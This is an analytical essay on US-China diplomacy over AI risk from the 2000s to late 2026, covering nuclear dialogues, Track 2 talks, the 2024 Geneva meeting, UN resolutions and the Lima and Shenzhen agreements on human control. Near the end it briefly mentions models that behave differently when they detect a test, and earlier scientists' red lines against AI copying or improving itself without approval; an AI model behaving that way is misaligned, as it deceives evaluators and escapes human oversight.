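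The best-documented case is that of permissive action links, locks American engineers developed to stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. American policymakers were more wary of sharing the locks with Pakistan because, according to RAND, they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over them. RAND also found that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with Pakistan and China.

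A similar fear motivated the 1999 law that limits American military contacts with the PLA. But the Pentagon asked for talks on AI risk anyway, so the fear of helping China cannot have been decisive in Washington.

Suspicion of the other side's motives is easier to document in China. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, reports that Chinese experts believed the United States wanted to contain China and possibly change its regime. They resisted American calls for official dialogue and for more openness about nuclear forces. They argued that China, with its small arsenal, needs secrecy to deter an attack, because an enemy that does not know what China has cannot be sure of destroying it all. People who think this way may see an invitation to discuss safety as an attempt to gather intelligence. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a military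 that believes it is behind may not want to reveal by how much. But no Chinese official seems to have given this as the reason for turning the Pentagon down.

Rivalry can also lead governments to cooperate with other partners instead. Governments agree on rules faster with their friends, and can then present those rules to everyone else as the norm. In 2021 the NSCAI recommended that the United States work with its allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. In a Sandia National Laboratories report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) found the same preference in later years. The United States did much of its work on AI rules through the G7, to which China does not belong, while Chinese policy papers consistently favoured the United Nations.

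The clearest example of rivalry shaping AI cooperation before 2023 is the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined partly to unite democracies against China. But a partnership among allies does not rule out separate talks with China, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended both in the same chapter of its report.

### China's reluctance was older than the AI race

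The United States had been asking China for strategic talks long before either government worried much about AI. Zhang (2024), a Chinese security scholar on the academic committee of Tsinghua's CISS, traces the requests to 2005, when President George W. Bush personally proposed to President Hu Jintao that the commander of China's nuclear missile force visit the United States. The two militaries held their first nuclear dialogue in Washington in 2008, but China then broke off the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

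The Obama administration tried again in its 2010 review of nuclear policy, which called for high-level discussions with China. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, suggested a dedicated dialogue during a visit to China in 2011. The Diplomat (2016), a magazine on Asian affairs, described China's response as "congenial aloofness" and inferred from a senior American official's remarks that, as of May 2016, the United States was still seeking such a forum and China was still resisting.

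The US and Chinese governments held very few official meetings on nuclear policy from 2004 to 2019, but experts met unofficially. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, counts 22 of these unofficial meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving officials and military officers also took part, the officials in a private capacity.

The history of military AI is very similar. The Americans asked for official talks, the Chinese declined, and experts met unofficially. On nuclear weapons, this pattern began more than a decade before China published its AI plan and continued afterwards. In May 2021 the American ambassador Robert Wood complained that Beijing was unwilling to set up expert discussions "similar to those we have with Russia", according to The Business Standard's *US says China is resisting bilateral nuclear talks*. The NSCAI had made much the same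 complaint two months earlier.

China was open to some security talks. It took part in the Strategic Security Dialogue in 2016. It later rejected the Trump administration's proposal for three-way arms control talks with Russia, but expressed willingness to talk in other settings, such as a bilateral dialogue or a meeting of the five recognised nuclear powers (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*). Wood's complaint suggests that this offer had led to little by 2021.

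China's reasons for secrecy about nuclear weapons apply only partly to AI. Two militaries could compare ways of testing image-recognition software without revealing where they keep their missiles. The PLA's reasons for refusing to discuss AI may therefore not have been the same.

China ended the 2008 process over Taiwan. If that dispute could stop strategic talks then, the securitization of AI did not create the obstacle. A defender of the crowding-out claim could cite the same dispute, along with Chinese experts' worries about containment, as evidence that rivalry was behind the older reluctance too. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim, which was originally about the years after 2017.

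Rivalry may have made the obstacle worse. Zhao (2024) writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before addressing nuclear issues. If Chinese officials took the same view of AI, every new sanction or tariff after 2017 gave them another reason to delay cooperation.

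### An American retreat, and then the pandemic

The United States may also have lost interest in standing dialogues generally. The first Trump administration left senior posts empty, withdrew from UNESCO and let the economic dialogue with China lapse. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the blog's 2026 essay contest, argues that climate cooperation depended on support from the top and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew it. Trump was also pulling the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which almost every country had joined, so rivalry with China explains only part of the decline.

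But the same administration was still willing to talk to adversaries about dangerous weapons. It held several rounds of strategic talks with Russia between September 2017 and August 2020, as Reif and Bugos record. An American retreat helps explain why the broad civilian dialogues with China ended, and with them a chance to raise AI, but it does not explain the gap in military talks, because the Americans were the ones asking for those.

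The pandemic came too late to explain how the gap began, since the four dialogues that Trump and Xi had set up had stopped meeting by 2019. It could still have prevented their revival, and it did disrupt arms control between the United States and Russia. Inspectors stopped visiting nuclear sites in March 2020 and had not resumed by late 2021. Bugos (2021) reports in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* that the commission overseeing the two countries' main nuclear treaty did not meet again until October 2021.

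Governments that wanted to talk during the pandemic could generally do so. American and Russian officials held strategic talks in the summer of 2020 and met again in Geneva in July 2021. American and Chinese defence officials spoke by video that September, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group had already moved online. The pandemic was probably a bigger obstacle to starting new talks than to continuing existing ones, because discussing military secrets over video is harder for strangers than for people who already know each other.

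### Few governments wanted talks on frontier risk

A simpler explanation for the lack of US–China cooperation on severe harm from the most capable AI systems is that governments were not yet interested. Bucknall and colleagues note that senior officials only recently took up AI, and that it first reached summit level in 2023, when Biden and Xi met. The first UN resolution on AI, sponsored by the United States, came only in March 2024. Before 2023, the United States had no standing official dialogue on frontier risk even with its allies Britain and Japan, so rivalry is not needed to explain why it had none with China.

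Rivalry might have kept official interest in AI risk low, since officials who think of AI as a race have less reason to ask where it is heading. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues similarly that in 2021 and 2022, people in Washington who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry mainly about China misusing it, and that American policy has since blocked progress on international safety rules. The essay is a polemic against export controls, but the change it describes is plausible. Still, other governments, including many that were not trying to beat China at AI, showed no more official interest in frontier risk, which suggests that the subject's novelty mattered more.

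Weak demand explains the lack of talks on other risks much less well. In September 2020 the Pentagon's AI centre started the AI Partnership for Defense, in which officials from the United States and 12 friendly countries discussed the responsible use of military AI. A year later the United States and the European Union set up a Trade and Technology Council, whose work included trustworthy AI. China belonged to neither group, but American officials clearly had the time and the desire to discuss the military and civilian risks of AI with other governments.

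We would expect that difference if rivalry mattered. But it does not show that the AI race was responsible, because for decades the United States had given its allies military information that it would never have given China.

### The comparison with Russia

The United States was also on very bad terms with Russia in these years. It had imposed sanctions over Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, and its intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. If hostility alone prevented official talks about AI, the two governments should not have held any.

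The United States and Russia held a few talks that covered emerging technologies. The NSCAI reported in 2021 that officials had recently used the US–Russia Strategic Security Dialogue, traditionally a forum on nuclear weapons, to discuss emerging technologies and space security. Biden and Vladimir Putin relaunched strategic talks that June. Delegations led by the American deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, and a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, met in Geneva on 28 July. According to Reif and Bugos, an American official told reporters afterwards that the delegations had touched on the strategic implications of AI.

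On 30 September the two sides agreed to set up two working groups, one on future arms control and one on "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects". AI was a small part of the talks. The second group's name is broad enough to include it, but Bugos expected that group to deal with weapons such as hypersonic missiles and tactical nuclear arms.

The comparison shows that hostile countries can still hold official talks about AI. It is a weaker guide to what would have happened with China, because the United States and Russia had reasons to meet that did not apply to China. New START, the treaty limiting their deployed strategic nuclear weapons, was due to expire in 2026, so they had to discuss what would replace it. They also had decades of practice negotiating over nuclear weapons. In *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, McKeon and Melamed contrast this history with US–China relations,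 which had "almost no tradition" of bilateral dialogue on strategic issues.

American officials who wanted to raise AI with the Russians could do so at an existing meeting. With China, someone had to set up a meeting or persuade the other side to change the agenda. RAND found the same problem with the nuclear locks, where experts who had never worked together could not easily start when they needed to.

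Russia was also a nuclear equal but not a serious competitor for leadership in AI, so American officials had less reason to fear that talks would help a Russian company catch up. The comparison therefore tests the effect of general hostility, but not the effect of technological competition.

The United States suspended its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The two governments had half a century of experience in holding such talks, but the hostility was severe enough to end them.

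### Researchers kept working together

American and Chinese researchers were writing papers together about AI risk while their governments were not discussing it. Bucknall and colleagues measured this collaboration with data from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research worldwide. For each year, they took the AI safety papers with authors at American organisations and calculated the share that also had authors in each foreign country. A paper by American, Chinese and British researchers counted once for China and once for Britain. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

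In 2017, the year the rivalry over AI began, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on American safety papers, and it stayed ahead in every later year measured. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, so China led only within a fairly small part of the field.

The ranking is also weaker evidence of closeness between the two countries than it seems, because China was producing far more safety research than Britain. Between 2019 and 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with American authors, 6,772 with Chinese authors and 2,471 with British authors. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period and Britain's by 119%. Even with no preference for Chinese partners, American researchers would have found more and more potential partners in China.

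Only a fraction of this work can have dealt with severe harm from advanced systems. The American articles made up about 21% of the world total, which implies more than 50,000 safety articles worldwide in six years. Much AI safety research concerns everyday reliability, such as whether a program still recognises a road sign in bad light.

Cooperation on AI in general was larger still. Stanford's AI institute counted 9,660 joint papers by American and Chinese researchers in 2021, far more than for any other pair of countries and about five times as many as in 2010 (Stanford HAI, 2022). The institute's next annual report put the increase since 2010 at about four times rather than five, and found that the number rose by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the smallest annual increase since 2010.

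*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which cites these later figures, takes the slowdown as a sign that rivalry was already hurting research. This may be right. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, found a similar pattern across the sciences: the two countries quickly grew closer, then started to drift apart. But the pandemic also kept students and visiting scholars at home in 2020 and 2021, and we can't tell from the slowdown alone how much each cause contributed. Papers also take time to write, so some of those published in 2021 came from projects that began before the worst years for diplomatic relations.

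The co-authorship data are good evidence that rivalry did not stop every kind of cooperation. They also show that people in both countries knew and cared enough about AI safety to have advised official talks. But they do not show whether rivalry stopped those talks, because two professors do not need their governments' permission to write a paper about neural networks, and their universities usually welcome it. China Focus makes a similar point about unofficial dialogues on AI, which are funded by private foundations and so do not depend on diplomatic agreements or government budgets. If rivalry works by making meetings politically risky for officials, we should expect cooperation in research to survive.

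### Official talks began when rivalry was sharper

Competition over AI does not always prevent the United States and China from discussing it. The two governments finally held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when their competition was by most measures fiercer than in 2019. In 2019 the United States had blacklisted particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 it restricted the whole of China's access to advanced chips, and a year later it tightened the rules. The Cairo Review's essay describes these controls as part of a steady campaign to keep advanced AI hardware from Chinese firms.

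The United States and China held a dialogue on nuclear issues in November 2023, the first since 2018, but it had no concrete outcomes, according to SIPRI. China then left American proposals for reducing nuclear risks unanswered, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The AI meeting therefore can't be explained simply as part of a broad new willingness to discuss dangerous weapons.

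Relations had nevertheless improved since the balloon incident in early 2023. Biden and Xi met in California that November, and their defence officials resumed policy talks in January 2024. This sequence fits what Zhao heard from Chinese officials, who wanted the political relationship stabilised first. Day-to-day diplomacy was becoming calmer even as the long-term competition over AI intensified, and it may have mattered more for whether officials could meet. But calmer relations were probably not enough without interest in the subject. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in their trade war at a fairly friendly meeting in Osaka in June 2019, but the meeting did not lead to talks on AI.

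The biggest change between 2019 and 2024 was in AI itself. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, heads of government were discussing what advanced systems might do. Rivalry and interest in the subject had both increased, so comparing the two years cannot separate their effects, though it does show that strong interest can outweigh strong rivalry.

Rivalry may still have delayed the Geneva talks, which came 18 months after ChatGPT, but any delay was probably short. Even the United States and Britain, which trust each other about as much as any two countries do, did not sign an agreement to test advanced AI together until April 2024, one month before the talks.

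### Competition can also bring governments to the table

Rivalry sometimes encourages governments to join international talks, because staying out of a rule-making body leaves a rival with more influence there. Concern about losing influence to China helped bring the United States into the Global Partnership on AI and back to UNESCO. It also persuaded the Commerce Department to let American engineers keep sharing technical information in standards meetings that Huawei attended.

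The same thing seems to have happened at the United Nations in 2024. In March, China co-sponsored the American resolution on AI, along with more than 120 other countries. In July, the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI, and the Chinese ambassador publicly thanked the United States, as Camp and Bachman record. Both governments wanted the goodwill of developing countries and probably saw little to gain by opposing a popular text.

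A government that worries about a rival's influence in an international body can also try to weaken the body or stay out of it. China Focus reports that in 2025 the second Trump administration told its agencies to counter Chinese influence in bodies that govern AI. That September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. A few weeks later Xi proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Competition gave China a reason to propose a new institution and the United States a reason to distrust it.

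Governments compete for influence mainly in forums such as the G20 and the UN, where they can win over other countries, rather than in closed meetings with a rival. Rivalry could therefore have encouraged the United States and China to take part in multilateral talks while discouraging bilateral ones. This fits what they did between 2017 and 2022, when they accepted common texts at the G20 and in the UN weapons talks but never set up a dialogue of their own. When both attended the same forum, they were not necessarily cooperating, since each may have come partly to monitor the other.

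### Necessary, sufficient or contributory

Rivalry alone was not enough to keep the two governments from talking, since they talked in 2024, when they were competing over AI more intensely than before. Whether the gap would have existed without rivalry depends on the type of risk.

The United States and China would very likely have had no standing talks on frontier AI risk before 2023 even without their rivalry, since allied governments had none either.

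Some form of rivalry was probably necessary for the gap in cooperation on military AI. The Pentagon discussed the subject with friendly countries and wanted to discuss it with China, whose military would have had much less reason to refuse if it had not regarded the United States as a likely enemy. But China had been avoiding official nuclear talks since the 2000s because of Taiwan, its smaller arsenal and its suspicion of American aims. The newer rivalry over AI seems to have made this existing reluctance harder to overcome, though it might have made no difference to the two refusals Gregory Allen described.

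The effect of rivalry is hardest to judge for civilian risks, such as bias and threats to privacy. Worsening relations helped to end the regular meetings where officials could have raised these subjects, so rivalry probably reduced the opportunities to discuss them. Vacant posts in Washington and the Trump administration's lack of interest in such meetings also reduced those opportunities. Neither government is known to have had a proposal for bilateral talks on civilian AI refused, and Xi did not pursue the G20 meeting he suggested in 2020.

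The available evidence doesn't show why the PLA kept AI off the agenda. The rivalry of these years would deserve much more of the blame if Chinese records showed that officers refused because of American sanctions or the blacklisting of Chinese technology companies, but very little if the officers gave the same reasons their predecessors had given about nuclear weapons.

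## What did later diplomacy build on?

American and Chinese officials accepted their first joint text on frontier risk in November 2023 and held their first bilateral talks on AI in May 2024. Earlier work shaped some of the later agreements, most clearly a UN resolution and a statement on nuclear weapons, both from 2024. Most of the others resemble proposals made before 2023 but have no other visible connection to that period.

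By 2022 experts had proposed official talks, crisis lines, shared definitions and limits on AI weapons, so almost any later agreement would resemble one of their proposals. The table grades each link by the evidence for it. "Documented" means officials cited an earlier text or repeated a specific commitment from it. "Asserted" means participants say there was a link. "Sequence" means only that one came after the other.

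| Date | Step | Closest precedent before 2023 | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | G20 and UNESCO wording on ethics | Sequence |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | Calls for official talks | Sequence |
| March 2024 | American resolution at the UN | UNESCO Recommendation | Documented |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Calls for official talks | Sequence |
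| July 2024 | Chinese resolution at the UN | China's 2017 promise of more international cooperation | Sequence |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | American nuclear policy | Documented |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Asserted |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue | Calls for official talks | Sequence |
| September 2026 | Agreement on an AI incident channel | Experts' ideas for crisis communication | Sequence |
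| November 2026 | Reported agreement on military AI | 2019 UN principles on autonomous weapons | Sequence |

### Bletchley and California

The first text that the United States and China both endorsed after 2022 was a non-binding call for responsible military use of AI. They endorsed it at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, about two weeks after Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing over the Chinese balloon. As they had before 2023, they accepted common wording in a large gathering while holding no talks of their own. China did not join a more detailed declaration on military AI that the United States had drafted. More than 50 other governments had joined it by mid-2024, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

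Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or lose control of them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China reached a separate agreement on testing new models.

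The Bletchley Declaration's list of concerns includes fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight, all of which appear in the 2019 G20 principles or the 2021 UNESCO Recommendation. But the declaration names neither text and refers only to efforts in existing international forums. By 2023 these words were so common in documents about AI that their reappearance is weak evidence that the declaration drew on either text. The passage on catastrophic harm, which made the declaration important, had no equivalent in either one.

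A better documented link is Yi Zeng, who served on UNESCO's drafting group and later on the advisory panel for the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley. His serving on both does not show that UNESCO's work affected the later panel's conclusions.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The NSCAI, Fu Ying and the Pentagon had all wanted official talks of some kind years earlier. Henry Kissinger had discussed the dangers of AI with Fu and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019. In October 2023, he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published an essay urging the two presidents to take up the subject when they met. The essay may have had some effect, since Kissinger had access to both governments, but neither credited him or any earlier proposal, and by that autumn AI was an obvious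 subject for a summit.

American defence officials had wanted to talk to the PLA about military AI, but in California the presidents agreed to talks led by diplomats and White House staff. Xi's consent therefore does not mean that the PLA had changed its mind.

### New talks among scientists

A new series of unofficial talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. Leading AI researchers held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, an English country house. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI development. They said, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass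 destruction. Further meetings followed in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

Staff from the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the Canadian company Cohere, also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023.

These exchanges drew little on the older Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose members were mainly security specialists worried about weapons and escalation. The scientists were worried about the models themselves. Tsinghua was involved in both, but through different people. The scientists' professional ties were probably more useful, since American and Chinese researchers had been publishing together on AI safety for years.

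The older group eventually took up advanced AI too, and its members disagreed about it. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of the webinar on the Track 2 talks, records Ryan Hass's impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, explained that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on practical uses and see intelligence as something that accumulates through experience, with no end point. Negotiators divided in the same way would have trouble agreeing on an agenda, because one side would think the other was worried about a distant or imaginary problem.

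### Why Geneva disappointed

Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed in January 2024 to hold the promised AI talks that spring, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. White House and State Department officials led the American side. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, which made the meeting look more like a discussion of US–China relations than a technical exchange.

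The delegations reached no decisions and issued no joint statement. China-US Focus had expected this, and its account shows how little the two sides' aims overlapped. The Americans wanted "guardrails" to keep competition from leading to conflict. The Chinese wanted the United States to relax its restrictions on advanced technology, and proposed joint research and development in place of those restrictions. They also wanted the UN to play a larger part in writing AI rules. The United States was not going to lift its chip controls in exchange for safety talks, and unless it eased them somewhat, China had less reason to offer anything.

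Hass later described the meeting to Brookings as "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result. His account is hard to reconcile with China-US Focus's statement that months of preparation preceded the meeting. Officials may have spent those months arranging the meeting without settling its purpose. Hass was not in the delegation, and as a leader of the Track 2 talks he has an interest in the view that governments need more groundwork. Still, the two sides' reported demands support his account.

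A month before the Geneva talks, Hass and Colin Kahl published advice for the two governments, based partly on their Track 2 experience. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had known each other for more than four years and had worked out how to discuss AI accidents without arguing over blame. Little of this seems to have carried over to Geneva, where the delegations talked about export controls and China's misuse of AI.

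The two defence ministries were absent, another break with earlier efforts. China-US Focus suggested including them in later rounds, but no later round took place under Biden.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The governments had more success at the UN General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The resolution encourages governments and companies to test AI systems before and after release, protect privacy and human rights, and help poorer countries share in the benefits. On 1 July it adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

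The clearest documented link between this period and the one before it is in the preamble of the March resolution, where the drafters cited UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so American diplomats could not back the Recommendation then. They gave it some of that backing by citing it in their own resolution. But a citation in a preamble usually just acknowledges earlier work and does not commit a government to following UNESCO's advice on, say, mass surveillance.

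The Chinese resolution cites the American one from March and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese officials use similar language to criticise American export controls, but the United States could sponsor the resolution because it does not mention those controls.

Both resolutions apply only to civilian AI. They continued the kind of cooperation that had already worked at the G20, where the United States and China could accept broad principles on jobs, rights and development without discussing their armed forces.

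### Did Track 2 shape the nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and said both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included this in their public accounts of the meeting.

The statement is not binding, and neither government explained what "human control" requires. A country could use AI to interpret radar signals, choose targets and recommend a launch without breaking the promise, as long as a person made the final decision. If the AI mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, that person might still approve a strike. But the statement was the two presidents' first agreement on a military use of AI, so it is the best test of whether the unofficial dialogues had affected policy.

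Two people connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have suggested that later diplomacy built on it. Kahl said at the January 2025 webinar that the experts had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and he was proud that the presidents had then "endorsed this principle". According to Brookings, Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, went further and credited the published glossary.

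Kahl described the experts' agreement and then the presidents', but did not say that one caused the other or name an official who had used the group's work. He also did not say when the experts had agreed. The leaders of the dialogue did not report such an agreement in their essays of December 2020, so it may date from after 2022. Forrest's explanation is less convincing, because the American glossary came out only 11 weeks before Lima and the presidents' statement defined no terms. Negotiators could have seen drafts, but nobody has said they did.

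The idea also had a history inside the US government. In 2021 the NSCAI recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press China and Russia to say the same. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France made that commitment in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Pentagon repeated it that October in its review of nuclear policy. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, a senior State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make similar statements.

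Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon when it published the 2022 review, and he joined the dialogue after leaving government. He may well have brought the principle from the government to the Track 2 talks. The US government had already adopted the principle, so the American experts did not need to persuade it to do so.

China's agreement is harder to explain, and Track 2 might have helped bring it about. Chinese experts could have told officials in Beijing what the Americans meant by human control, and reassured them that the promise was not a trick to expose China's nuclear forces. Dong said the group working on definitions had used the phrase "meaningful human control" to explore how the two countries' technical traditions and security cultures differ. The Chinese team included people with military and intelligence connections who could have passed this on. But when the webinar's moderator asked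 Xiao Qian how the dialogue had measured up to its early hopes, Xiao spoke of understanding and trust among the experts, and did not mention Lima.

China may also have agreed because it gave up little by making the promise. The Communist Party has always kept tight control of China's nuclear weapons, and its leaders are unlikely to want a machine to decide whether to use them.

The case for giving some credit to the official talks of 2024 is stronger. The White House's account of Lima presented the leaders' agreement on AI as building on the Geneva meeting and the two UN resolutions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, goes further and says that the Geneva dialogue "produced" the nuclear agreement. The agreement came six months after the dialogue, and China suspended separate nuclear talks in July 2024 because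 of American arms sales to Taiwan. Treating the nuclear agreement as a matter of AI safety may have let the leaders reach it while those talks were suspended. If so, the Geneva meeting was of some use, though it was disappointing.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that Track 2 produced the nuclear statement. Track 2 may have helped China accept an American proposal, but confirming this would require either an account from someone on the Chinese side or a record showing that the experts' work reached the negotiators.

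Ideas also passed from governments to the experts. In 2022, China, the United States and the three other recognised nuclear powers published an official glossary of nuclear terms after about ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao told the webinar that this had encouraged the Track 2 teams to write their own glossary on AI. The experts thought that if the five governments could agree on such sensitive terms, they could attempt the same for AI. Official cooperation on a related subject before 2023 was therefore useful to the experts' work on AI.

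### The 2026 dialogue

The second Trump administration did not continue the Geneva talks. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States refused to. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a broader discussion of safety, saying the countries should "check brakes before setting off".

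Members of the Tsinghua centre published proposals in the days around the summit. Xiao recommended narrow cooperation, including technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures. He thought a complete ban on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons was unrealistic, so the governments should agree on which uses were unacceptable.

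An incident channel followed four months later, but American and Chinese officials could have taken the idea from several sources. Xiao's proposal drew on years of Track 2 discussion of crisis management, so the dialogue may have contributed. The idea also had many other supporters by then. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had called for incident reporting and crisis communication in May. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked governments in September to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats. The nuclear hotlines of the Cold War were another possible source.

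The new talks began within trade negotiations, not in a security dialogue or through the foreign ministries. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their eighth round of economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but the two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had used the meetings just before Xi's visit to work on the incident channel.

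Trade officials had a practical advantage because they were already meeting regularly. Before 2023, the lack of such meetings had made it harder to raise a new subject like AI. But the trade talks of 2026 grew out of the tariff disputes of Trump's second term, not the economic dialogue that had lapsed in 2017, so any habit of contact the governments drew on was recent.

Trump and Xi completed the agreement in Washington in late September. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis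 communications.

The White House said the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". This difference was harmless, but the lack of a definition for "incident" could cause trouble. Berkowitz noted that neither government had explained how serious an event must be before it warns the other, or what a warning should contain.

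Chinese negotiators apparently knew that these details were missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue cover?"), an article from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, quotes a person involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been too short. The article predicted that officials would work on a shared scale of AI risks in November. They would also have to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not.

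Outside experts had similar hopes. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said one good result would be for the November meeting to become a regular dialogue. He also suggested exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also speaking there, thought the two sides could start by discussing incidents that were already public and expand from there. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for these talks because the countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

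### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent raised expectations for November by saying that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the governments expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before their release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. But Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reported that, on the eve of the meeting, American officials said it would concentrate on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

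Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced what would be the two countries' broadest agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

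The two promises differ. Taken literally, the first would cover a missile defence system that fires by itself because an incoming missile leaves no time for a human decision. Such systems have existed for decades, and American policy allows them. The second would cover them only if shooting down a missile counted as a "major" action, a term Bessent did not define.

The Chinese account is also much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the countries should communicate more about AI safety and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military AI. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had reported the nuclear promise. Xi may have agreed with Trump in general terms that Bessent then described as a military agreement, or the Chinese side may have preferred not to publicise a military agreement.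 Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

If a text appears, its closest precedent will be the UN's 2019 principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. That principle is weaker than what Bessent described, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon's action without having approved it.

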